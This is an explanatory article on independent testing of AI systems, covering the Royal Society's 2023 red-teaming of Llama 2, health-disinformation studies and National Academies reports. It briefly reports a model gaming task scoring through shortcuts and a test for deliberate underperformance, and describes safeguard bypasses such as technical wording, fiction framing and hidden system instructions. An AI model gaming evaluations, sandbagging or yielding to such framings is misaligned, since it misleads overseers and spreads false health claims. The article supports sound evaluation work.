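# External stress testing of AI systems by independent scientists and national academies

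## What an outside test of an AI system is and who carries one out

An outside test of an AI system is done by people outside the company that built it. They examine what the system can do, how it behaves, and whether its protections hold when someone tries to bypass them. The testers may be university scientists, staff of a non-profit or a government institute, or specialists whom the company has hired for a few weeks. National academies, which are self-governing bodies of elected scientists that advise governments and the public, also take part, but they have mostly convened scientists and reviewed evidence and have done little hands-on testing.

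Who does the testing matters because AI companies tie release decisions to the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are typically sets of conditional promises. For instance, a company may promise to tighten security and add monitoring if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Several companies released models that year with extra protections because their tests could not rule out such help. Internal teams normally run these tests, and outsiders test alongside them or afterwards.

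### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model loses the "frontier" label as better ones appear, so officials who need a more stable definition have to choose a measure. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. Users almost always interact with a system, which the developer builds by adding a chat window, filters and tools such as web search to the model. A careful tester reports whether the test covered the model or the system.

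An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, the tester writes a set of tasks, the model attempts each one, and a person or a program marks the answers. The tester then compares the score with those of other models, those of people who did the same tasks, or a threshold that the developer set beforehand. Some evaluations measure people instead. An uplift study gives one group the model and another group, say, only the internet, and compares how well they do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the wider judgement, which may also rest on documents and interviews. Outsiders can therefore assess a model without using it themselves.

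In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Red-teamers can try whatever might work and don't have to follow a fixed list of tasks. Very simple methods sometimes succeed. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

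A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Bengio and colleagues include steps that developers take while building a model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. The glossary in OpenAI's playbook includes only the protections around a model or product, such as filters and monitors, so "the safeguards held" can mean different things in different sources. A model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen counts as a success in a test of safeguards, but a tester who wants to know whether the model *could* explain it has learned nothing.

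"Stress test" has no fixed technical meaning in AI, and the glossaries of the *International AI Safety Report* and OpenAI's playbook don't define it. In banking, it is a specific procedure in which supervisors work out whether a bank's capital would survive a recession that they specify. In AI, people use the term for any test that pushes a system towards failure, such as searching for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, or giving a model longer and longer tasks until it loses track of what it is doing. In another example, Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in such tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 information implying that a high score might block its release, then checked whether it deliberately underperformed.

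An outside evaluator is a person or body that tests a model and is not part of its developer. Many sources also call this a "third-party evaluator". Government testers count as outsiders under this definition, and OpenAI discusses the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, alongside that of Apollo and the non-profit METR.

### Conducting, hosting and reviewing

Reports that "independent scientists tested the model" often blur three roles.

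Conducting a test means giving the model tasks and scoring the results. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. It first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then examined the runs and found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. To make this kind of correction, testers need access to the records of the runs as well as the final scores.

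A host brings the testers together, sets their task and arranges their access to the model. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, did this in 2023 when it gathered scientists to probe Meta's language model Llama 2. The scientists did the testing, but a host still has a good deal of influence over the result because it chooses who comes and what they look for.

Reviewers work from evidence that other people produced. The largest example is the *International AI Safety Report*, for which a team of more than 30 writers synthesised existing research and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences were among the draft's civil-society reviewers. For this report, the two academies commented on a synthesis of other people's research and did not test any models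 themselves.

The roles can be hard to tell apart even within one engagement between a developer and an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for which its members use outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by running tests or reviewing what the developer has done. An outsider who repeats the developer's test may find that the score shifts with small changes in the wording of a prompt, or that the original testers made a mistake in running it. Other outsiders review the test's design without running it. They might ask whether a "capture the flag" contest, a hacking exercise in which players hunt for hidden information, measures real attacking skill or only skill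 at solving puzzles. This kind of review can show that a test measures the wrong thing but, as the Forum concedes, cannot catch errors that arise only when someone runs the test. The broadest form of confirmation checks the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

To test robustness, outsiders choose their own methods and see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. This is probably what most people mean by an independent test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Repeating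 the benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

Supplementation differs from the other two purposes because outsiders help the developer with its own assessment, usually when it lacks some expertise or is short of staff. A biologist who writes questions for a company's weapons test does useful work, perhaps work the company could not do itself, but is helping to produce the company's evidence rather than checking it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this sort of work is less about evaluating safety claims. A reader who learns only that outside experts took part cannot tell which of the three purposes they served.

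### The institutions

Six kinds of institution do most of this work. The table gives the usual pattern for each, and individual bodies depart from it.

| Type | Example | Usual role | Source of money | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National academies | Royal Society; US National Academies | Host and review | Government grants and contracts, endowments, gifts | None |
| Universities | The Princeton group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Conduct, mostly on released models | Research grants, university funds | None |
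| Non-profit evaluators | METR | Conduct, sometimes review | Mainly donations | None |
| Commercial testers | EquiStamp | Build and conduct tests | Clients' fees | None beyond the contract |
| Expert panels | Advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | Review | Mainly governments | None |
| Government AI institutes | UK AISI; the US centre CAISI, now called CAISSI | Conduct | Taxes | Differ by country; British and US testing has rested largely on agreements with developers |

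The kinds overlap in practice. AISI runs its own tests, and its staff also formed part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that without technical standards their results were hard to compare. This is the industry's view of the people who check it, though none of the other sources contradicts that view.

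Commercial testers are probably the least familiar of the six. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his company had been asked for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would need to buy knowledge of such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

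As the last column of the table shows, hardly any outside testers can demand to see a model before its release. They depend on the developer's goodwill, which explains much of how they behave. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He said this dependence is why testers get little time with the models and face limits on how they can use them.

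### Why anyone wants outsiders

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own products, including what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model did in internal tests. Much of this never becomes public. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would remain a problem even if the science of testing were perfect, because policymakers would still lack the data.

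In most sciences, another laboratory can settle a doubtful result by repeating the experiment, but this is close to impossible with frontier models because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Outsiders can rerun a test on a finished model if the developer gives them access, but they cannot retrain the model to find out how a particular choice in training changed its behaviour. Leading companies also use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell, so a scientist with an ordinary account may be studying a model that is already behind the most advanced ones. The difficulty eases somewhat when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with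 enough computing power can then run and modify the model.

A company also has an incentive to cut testing short, because a delayed release may lose it customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Even if its staff act in good faith, a favourable result from them persuades outsiders less than the same result from someone with nothing to sell. People usually compare self-testing to students grading their own homework, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) do in the title of *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports distrust of self-testing with the track record of self-checking in other industries.

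*Frontier AI Auditing* sensibly argues against relying on companies to publish everything for anyone to check, because many of the details that bear on safety are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. A training recipe is a trade secret, and a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help the people it should stop. The paper proposes audits by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. These audits would cover the company's practices and the models it uses internally, as well as its products. Developers say that outsiders can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, since the people who built a system know it best. That seems right, but it is also a reason to give outsiders some of the same knowledge.

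A tester from outside the company is not necessarily independent. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that benchmarks, red teams and evaluation frameworks belong to the same ecosystem as the models and face the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives. For example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the frontier companies would fund and that would test models they volunteered up to thirty days before release. A commentator in Tech Policy Press objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers and is also funded largely by the firms it regulates. Those firms generally have to belong to it to do business with the public, whereas an AI company under his plan could decide which models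 to submit.

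## The Royal Society's 2023 test of Llama 2

On 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Royal Society hosted forty postgraduate students at its London headquarters, where they tried to make Meta's Llama 2 produce false scientific claims. A national academy is well suited to hosting such a test because it has no AI model to sell. Meta has since replaced Llama 2, so the results are out of date, but the test's design is still worth studying because academies have rarely organised hands-on testing.

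The Society partnered with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams founded and lead. It had helped run a far larger exercise that summer at the hacking conference DEF CON, where 2,200 people held 17,000 conversations with AI models, according to Computing's *The social engineering of the self*.

The exercise was partly independent of the government and Meta, the model's developer. The Royal Society's event page, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), described it as independent of the UK government and separate from the official programme leading up to the summit. But it was the afternoon session of a wider meeting, which Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, attended. Smith (2023), the Society's president, later called that meeting an "official pre-summit event". Time reported that Meta sent an observer and promised to use the findings to strengthen its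 safeguards.

### The design

Applicants needed a background in infectious disease or climate science but no experience of computing. *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, which the Royal Society published in May 2024, says the organisers wanted to see how well the model's safeguards stopped scientific disinformation and to find out what scientists could add to red teaming. An epidemiologist can spot a false claim about a vaccine that a software engineer would miss. Chowdhury told *Computing* that she also wanted red teaming to bring in structured feedback from the public, because people notice when a model misdescribes something they know from their own lives.

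COVID-19 and climate change suited the exercise because scientists had largely settled the main questions about both, so the graders had a standard for judging whether an answer was false. The Society cites "technical constraints" as the reason for testing only Llama 2. Anyone could download the model, so testing it did not require Meta's permission, although Meta cooperated. However, open release makes problems found in a test harder to fix, because improving the safeguards in the next version does not change the copies people already have.

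Each student played two of four characters, one per session. (The Society's press release in November 2023 mentioned only one each.) The characters came from the Society's 2022 report on online information:

- The Good Samaritan spreads falsehoods by accident while trying to help.
- The profiteer wants to sell something.
- The attention hacker enjoys causing disruption and provoking strong reactions.
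- The coordinated influence operator runs a campaign to advance an agenda.

The students used Humane Intelligence's software to work through a series of increasingly difficult challenges for each character. A Good Samaritan might ask for a summary of a contested topic, while a profiteer would seek scientific-sounding support for an untested product. Nine health and climate scientists and other academics advised on the scenarios. One suggested checking whether the model would pick out only the favourable studies of a weedkiller whose effects researchers still dispute. Another proposed comparing how readily it repeated an old conspiracy theory with how readily it made up a new one.

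The event lasted four hours, and the students spent about two of them working with the model. Nobody had screened them for skill with language models or trained them to get around safeguards. Before starting, they agreed not to use what they learned to cause harm. Chowdhury told Time that she wanted them to use "social engineering", meaning to persuade the model through conversation as an ordinary user might. Computer scientists had already bypassed some models' safeguards by adding long strings of characters to a request, and she was looking for weaknesses closer to everyday use.

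The students submitted conversations through the software, and the Society's published examples include the students' explanations of what was wrong with the answers. The students also filled in surveys before and after the event. Staff from the two organisations that ran the event graded the submissions in what the Society calls a "rapid analysis", using a simplified rubric that covered both the request and the answer. The published note does not include the rubric or a count of successes for each character.

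### What the students got out of the model

The students submitted about 260 answers, or six to seven each, and most contained apparent misinformation. Llama 2 generally refused requests that used familiar wording about COVID-19 or climate denial, and it blocked much discriminatory text. It did much worse on specialised subjects. Some students got past the safeguards by replacing an everyday term with a technical one. An unrelated phrase from physics worked several times. Another student put the request inside a piece of fiction. This suggests that the safeguards responded more to well-known words than to the truth of a claim.

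Llama 2 could make falsehoods look scientific. For one student it wrote an advertisement for an imaginary clean fuel, with precise percentages, one of which it credited to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Other answers included citations and made-up abstracts of journal articles. Bethan Cracknell Daniels, a dengue researcher at Imperial College London, told Time that the model had written her a campaign urging all children to have a dengue vaccine that doctors do not recommend for people who have never had the disease. The model had invented data to support the campaign. Time also reported an answer claiming that garlic and "miraculous herbs" helped to prevent COVID-19, although the Royal Society's press release, *Post-graduate science students break Large Language Model guardrails* (2023), stated that participants had failed to break the safeguards against common COVID-19 disinformation.

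Some of the most useful failures occurred when students were not trying to trick the model. A student playing a Good Samaritan asked about long Covid and got the answer that the condition did not exist. Another asked about heating homes with hydrogen and got the answer that the gas was not explosive under normal conditions, which the student thought echoed lobbying by the fossil fuel industry. The model's output also cast doubt on the human role in rising carbon dioxide, on which scientists agree. A better filter for malicious requests would not catch errors like these, since the person asking has no bad intent. The students suspected that Llama 2 had learned from pseudoscience and public relations material. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's answers and had not examined the training data.

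The Society's note is inconsistent about the Good Samaritans. In its findings, the Society describes the safeguards as effective against them, especially on well-documented topics such as vaccine risks, but in its conclusion it lists the Good Samaritans among the characters who were effective at producing misinformation. Both statements may be partly true, but readers can't check because the note doesn't give counts for each character.

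In surveys, the students reported less concern about misinformation in their own fields and more confidence about using language models in research after an afternoon of generating falsehoods. They also felt more able to generate harmful misinformation. The Society inferred from this that malicious users would not have much to learn.

### What the exercise could establish

One failure is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so the exercise didn't need a random sample or control group. Beginners found many failures in a couple of hours, which is good evidence that specialists could quickly get plausible falsehoods from Llama 2.

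The 260 answers students submitted cannot show how often Llama 2 failed. At least two of the challenges told students to submit a conversation once the model had produced something misleading, so a student who succeeded after nine unsuccessful attempts could have submitted only the tenth. Not every submission was a success, however, as the Society reproduces one in which the model refused.

Some of the verdicts are also open to argument. One student submitted an answer about Sweden's pandemic record, saying it might stir up division against ethnic minorities in Britain. The answer credited Sweden's success partly to its more homogeneous population, but it also attributed the worse outcomes among British minorities partly to inequalities in healthcare.

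Comparisons within the exercise are weak as well. The Society reports that students succeeded more often as profiteers, attention hackers and influence operators than as Good Samaritans. But each character had different tasks, and the malicious characters' tasks may have been easier. No group of students wrote disinformation without the model, so the exercise could not show how much the model helped. One participant thought its output was still easier to spot than well-crafted human disinformation. The exercise also tested only Llama 2, so it could not show whether the model was better or worse than its competitors.

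The organisers also studied the event by observing it and analysing the prompts, and presented the work at the EASST-4S conference in July 2024. They concluded that red teaming improves civil society's understanding of the weaknesses in language models and lets a wider range of experts help shape the models. The exercise supports this conclusion better than it supports the stronger claim that red teaming measures safety, though the organisers were assessing their own event.

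No one measured whether the falsehoods would persuade a reader, which takes a different kind of experiment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Plausible text can therefore change minds, but the number of plausible falsehoods a model produces is not a measure of how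 many people they would persuade.

### What a fixed protocol adds

A month before the students met, an Australian-led team had tested Llama 2 much more rigidly. *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team sent the same 40 requests to each of five chat services. Half asked for a blog post claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer, and half for one presenting an alkaline diet as a cure for cancer. Llama 2 wrote 36 of the 40 without any attempt to trick it. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote none, even after 80 further attempts using two common tricks.

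In this study, the number of attempts is known, and every service faced the same ones. GPT-4 wrote all 40 posts when the team used it through ChatGPT and none when they used it through Microsoft's Copilot. The surrounding system therefore mattered as much as the model, which the Royal Society's design could not have shown. Llama 2's result of 36 out of 40 may not apply to the version the students used, because the team reached theirs through a different service. When the researchers tried again twelve weeks later, Copilot also produced disinformation, a change that a one-day event could not have detected.

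*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by members of the same team, tested a different weakness. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can give the chatbot standing instructions that its users never see. The researchers used such instructions to tell five models to answer health questions falsely, in a formal and scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers 20 times out of 20, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20.

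In this set-up the person asking the question is the victim, whereas the Royal Society's students played the culprits in most of their roles. The risk extends beyond professional programmers. According to the University of South Australia (2025), the team also built a disinformation chatbot with a publicly available OpenAI tool, and found public chatbots already giving out false health information.

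The figures support a comparison between the five models under those instructions. Ten questions asked twice are too small a sample to show that four of the models would give false answers to every health question. The 88% is an average over these five models, and a sixth model that gave no false answers would have lowered it to 73%.

A failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to four chances to produce a piece of medical disinformation and counted a failure if it did so on any of them. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 49 of 50 cases. The topics ranged from plainly false claims, such as smoking being good for health, to claims without a clear answer, such as coffee being bad for the heart. Arguing the second kind of claim is much less serious, but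 the study counted both kinds equally.

### Tests of later models

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), by the same Australian-led team. In late November 2025, the team sent the same 90 prompts about six well-known health myths to each of six services. A third of the prompts asked for the falsehood directly, a third gave the model a role to play, and a third presented the request as fiction. Each prompt began a new conversation, and two reviewers coded the answers separately and agreed on every one. The table shows how many of the 30 prompts of each kind produced disinformation.

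| Service (model) | Direct request | Role to play | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only with direct requests, so a test that asks in only one way can miss failures. Llama 4, a successor to the Llama 2 model tested at the Royal Society, produced disinformation for 66 of the 90 prompts. ChatGPT had written such material readily in 2023 but now wrote none, so developers can evidently fix the problem, at least for these myths in English.

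The Royal Society's looser method is still useful because developers can easily prepare for a fixed list of famous myths, and Llama 2 was weakest on specialised topics that such a list would leave out. Scientists exploring freely can find new weak points, and a fixed protocol can then measure how common they are. The Society's recommendations for future exercises included participants from more countries, training in manipulative prompting, and scenarios set in an emerging crisis, when even experts do not yet know what is true.

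The Society does not appear to have run such an exercise on 2026 models or any others. Its 2024 report on AI in science suggested red teaming as one way to test safeguards (Royal Society, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings*, 2024). Alison Noble, the Society's foreign secretary, described its work since that report at a meeting in April 2026. Her examples were UNESCO's work on open science, international summits and talks with other governments, according to an attendee's notes (Madhavapeddy, *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*, 2026).

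## How national academies study and convene on AI testing

The Royal Society's session with Llama 2 was unusual for a national academy. Academies that take up AI testing usually ask a group of experts to review the evidence, or hold a meeting about how to test. The US National Academies are a good example because they publish their procedures. The three linked academies, for science, engineering and medicine, operate as private non-profits under a charter that Congress gave the science academy in 1863.

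*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists a 2024 expert group on the responsible use of AI in research, 2025 reports on biotechnology and the future of work, and a 2026 consultation on cybersecurity. The overview, dated 24 September 2026, mentions no hands-on testing of frontier models. It covers only highlights, but an article about AI safety would probably have mentioned such testing if the academies had done any.

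### From request to report

The National Academies' most formal product is the consensus study, which begins with a question from someone who can act on the answer. Under their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, they turn down projects that look like advocacy or have a foregone conclusion. A written statement of task then fixes what the study will cover. The US Department of Defense, acting on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was the main sponsor of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The study's committee thanked the department for its guidance in forming the scope, so a sponsor can influence the question.

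The Academies next recruit a committee of volunteers, who need not be elected members. The biology committee had twelve people, and its published list marks only one of them as a member of an academy. The twelve came from universities, government laboratories and companies, including Microsoft and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, and served as individuals.

Before the committee starts work, the National Academies check for conflicts of interest. They don't treat a strong opinion as a conflict, but they try to balance opinions across the committee. Someone with a conflict may serve only if the Academies cannot find an available person with the same expertise and no conflict. The Academies must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the report. This exception matters for AI because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers.

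The Academies' conflict-of-interest checks have drawn criticism. The Academies published disclosures only online until 2017, when they decided to print them in the reports as well, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, objected to a 14-member committee that reported on alleged overcharging by drug companies. Two members had disclosed conflicts, and POGO counted seven more with undisclosed ties.

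Committees gather evidence by reading the scientific literature, taking submissions from outsiders and making their own enquiries. Their evidence-gathering meetings are open to the public with few exceptions, according to the EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), which reproduces the Academies' guidance. The biology committee held three such meetings between August and October 2024. The speakers included David Baker and John Jumper, who understood the tools very well but had also helped to create them. They shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on designing proteins and predicting their structure.

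The committee writes its findings in private. The National Academy of Engineering says that closed meetings protect the draft from outside influence, and that the public gets only a brief summary and a list of the members present. A member who disagrees with the consensus may publish a dissent.

Outside experts then review the draft anonymously. They check that the evidence supports the conclusions and that the report answers the statement of task without going beyond it. Volunteers called review monitors decide whether the committee has dealt with the comments, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review signs off on the report. The sponsor and the public cannot see it until then. The published report names the reviewers, but they have not seen the final draft and the Academies do not ask them to endorse it.

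### A faster alternative

The biology report appeared in March 2025, nearly 17 months after the executive order that called for it and about nine months after the sponsors briefed the committee. The Academies also publish rapid expert consultations, in which a few specialists address a narrower topic without making policy recommendations. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is one of these.

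| | Biology report | Cybersecurity consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Consensus study | Rapid expert consultation |
| Published | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Authors | Committee of 12 | 3 experts |
| Funder | Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences | A family's charitable fund |
| Outside reviewers | 9 | 5 |
| Whose position it represents | The National Academies' | The authors' |
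| Formal recommendations | Yes | No |

The faster form keeps the outside review but drops the committee. Three people have less to negotiate than twelve, but officials can cite their work only as the view of three experts, not as the position of the Academies.

### The 2025 biology report

The Defense Department wanted to know how AI tools trained on biological data might help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic, and how the same tools might help prevent one. The committee used the symbol ΔAI for the extra capability from AI. It looked at specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. General-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, were outside the study's scope, so the committee wrote little about the frontier models that most outside testers examine. It did consider how chatbots might come to operate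 the specialised tools.

The committee relied on the literature, the public meetings, and a background paper it commissioned from Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford University and the Arc Institute. The committee used no classified information and did not try to judge which groups might want to carry out an attack.

The National Academies reached a different conclusion for each of three kinds of misuse:

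- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could already do this, and some of the designs might get past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The committee expected any harm to be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person as a virus can.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Some tools might predict particular features linked to virulence. They were limited by a shortage of data and by the complexity of the interactions involved.
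- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

In all three cases, someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory, which the committee considered a major barrier for anything as complex as a virus.

At a public meeting, vaccine researcher Jason McLellan told the committee that AlphaFold 3's online service had at first blocked experts who wanted to use it for an mpox vaccine, because its developers had restricted work on certain viruses. The experts got access after several weeks. A test that counted only how often the service refused dangerous requests would not have shown that its safeguards also blocked legitimate users.

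The main recommendation on evaluation was an "if-then" strategy for the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The agencies would watch for new datasets as well as new models, because a biological model cannot learn a skill without suitable data. AlphaFold, for instance, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. If researchers established clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and disease severity, the agencies would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk of its use in a weapon.

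The National Academies also wanted the agencies to set thresholds in advance that would trigger a risk assessment and protective measures. Testers could run the tools in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The approach is sensible because it focuses testing where a new danger is most likely to appear. But the committee left the hardest part to the agencies: choosing the thresholds and deciding what counts as "predictably".

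The committee's finding that no tool could design any new virus was soon out of date. In September 2025, six months after the report, researchers including Hie posted a paper on using AI models of genomes to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the paper. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so the work did not demonstrate a pandemic threat. Watching for new datasets would probably have given little warning, since these models learn from DNA sequences, which the committee had named as one of the few plentiful kinds of biological data.

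A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes AI tools that help design whole genomes, though it says genome models still have several limitations. It also reports that Claude, a chatbot outside the committee's scope, working on its own, designed proteins that bound to chosen targets in laboratory tests. A committee could reasonably separate specialised tools from general-purpose models in 2024, but it would find that separation hard to defend now.

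The Academies will not update the report to reflect later science, although they may commission a new study. Their rules allow only minor factual corrections soon after publication. An official who downloads the report today will still read that no tool can currently design a virus, and the word "currently" is the only warning that this may be out of date.

### The 2026 cybersecurity consultation

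The Academies asked three experts how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, what risks might arise from attacks on AI systems themselves, and which measurements could track the changes. The experts, Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), drew on their own knowledge and the technical literature. They also consulted five outside specialists, including a Google employee and the head of Texas Cyber Command, and discussed the subject with the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience.

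They concluded that AI would favour attackers in the near term. An attacker needs only one weakness and can use AI to find and exploit it faster. A defender has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them, and AI cannot speed up that work as easily. In the longer term, defenders might gain the advantage by using AI to search their own systems continuously for flaws. "The short-term outlook is concerning, but the longer-term outlook is cautiously optimistic," England said in the Academies' news release (Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*).

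The National Academies consultation warns that AI's hacking abilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. Experts have no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well an AI system attacks or defends, or for tracking its progress. Generative models also lack clear guarantees about their behavior, so a single run is weak evidence and testers have to estimate how often a system succeeds.

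Government institutes, developers and commercial testers all test the hacking ability of AI systems, but they have not agreed on a common method.

The consultation came close to recommending remedies, although its statement of task ruled out formal recommendations and policy advice. It said that progress would depend on better measurement and on companies and governments working together on shared frameworks, standards and facilities for evaluation. It also said that restricting access to the most advanced models could gain time, but only until similar abilities spread around the world. It did not say which agency should build the shared facilities or who should pay for them. A consensus committee could have answered both questions, though probably months later.

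### The September 2026 conference and BEACON

On 22 and 23 September 2026, researchers met at the National Academy of Sciences building in Washington to discuss how to evaluate AI in the life sciences. According to the agenda of the National Academies' *Science of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2026), evaluation is "becoming a science". The organisers planned sessions on the statistics of testing, past evaluations that had failed, and AI agents whose work cannot be checked against a fixed answer key. Another session dealt with contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

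The two-day conference devoted 45 minutes to a session on safety, risk and adversarial evaluation. Four parallel discussions covered medicine, drug discovery, public health and biological research. The agenda ended with a keynote on "a path forward" and set aside no time to agree on a joint statement. Kearney's overview, published the day after the conference ended, does not mention the conference. Even if the Academies publish proceedings, their rules attribute the opinions in that document to the individual participants.

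The organisers gave an hour to BEACON, the Benchmarking, Evaluation, and Assessment Consortium for Science. Five organisations had launched it in February, as Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026) announced. Conscience, a Canadian non-profit that promotes open drug research, coordinates the work.

BEACON uses a method called critical assessment, in which independent teams try to solve the same problem and assessors compare their answers with a trusted result. The best-known example is CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that is now in its seventeenth round and that made AlphaFold well known. Its organisers use structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The same approach could help outside testers of frontier models, who constantly face the problem that a model may have seen the test material in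 training. They would need a steady supply of questions with unpublished answers.

So far, BEACON does not test AI systems for safety. Conscience's *BEACON* lists six initial areas, including the machinery of cells, drug discovery and the assessment of scientific papers, and none concerns misuse or safeguards. The consortium wants to become an unbiased judge of scientific rigour. It is also seeking funding partners and offers them seats on its governance committee, so it will need firm rules to stop funders from influencing challenges in which their own models compete.

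### Academies elsewhere and international panels

Some national academies are also large research organisations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs more than a hundred research institutes, including an Institute of Automation that works on AI. When researchers at such an institute test a model, they publish the result as their own research, not as the academy's advice to the government. Germany's Leopoldina and the French Académie des sciences work mainly through statements and reports by their members and other experts. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, issues joint statements on their behalf. A finding about an AI model that a headline credits to "the academy" can therefore be a laboratory result or a committee's opinion.

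Governments have also set up international panels of scientists. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 draft two academies helped to review, works much like a consensus study. It cites very recent material, including papers that have not been peer reviewed and developers' own accounts of their models, such as Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This keeps the report up to date, but some of the evidence comes from the companies it discusses. Later editions can correct a finding that no longer holds, which a single academy study cannot do.

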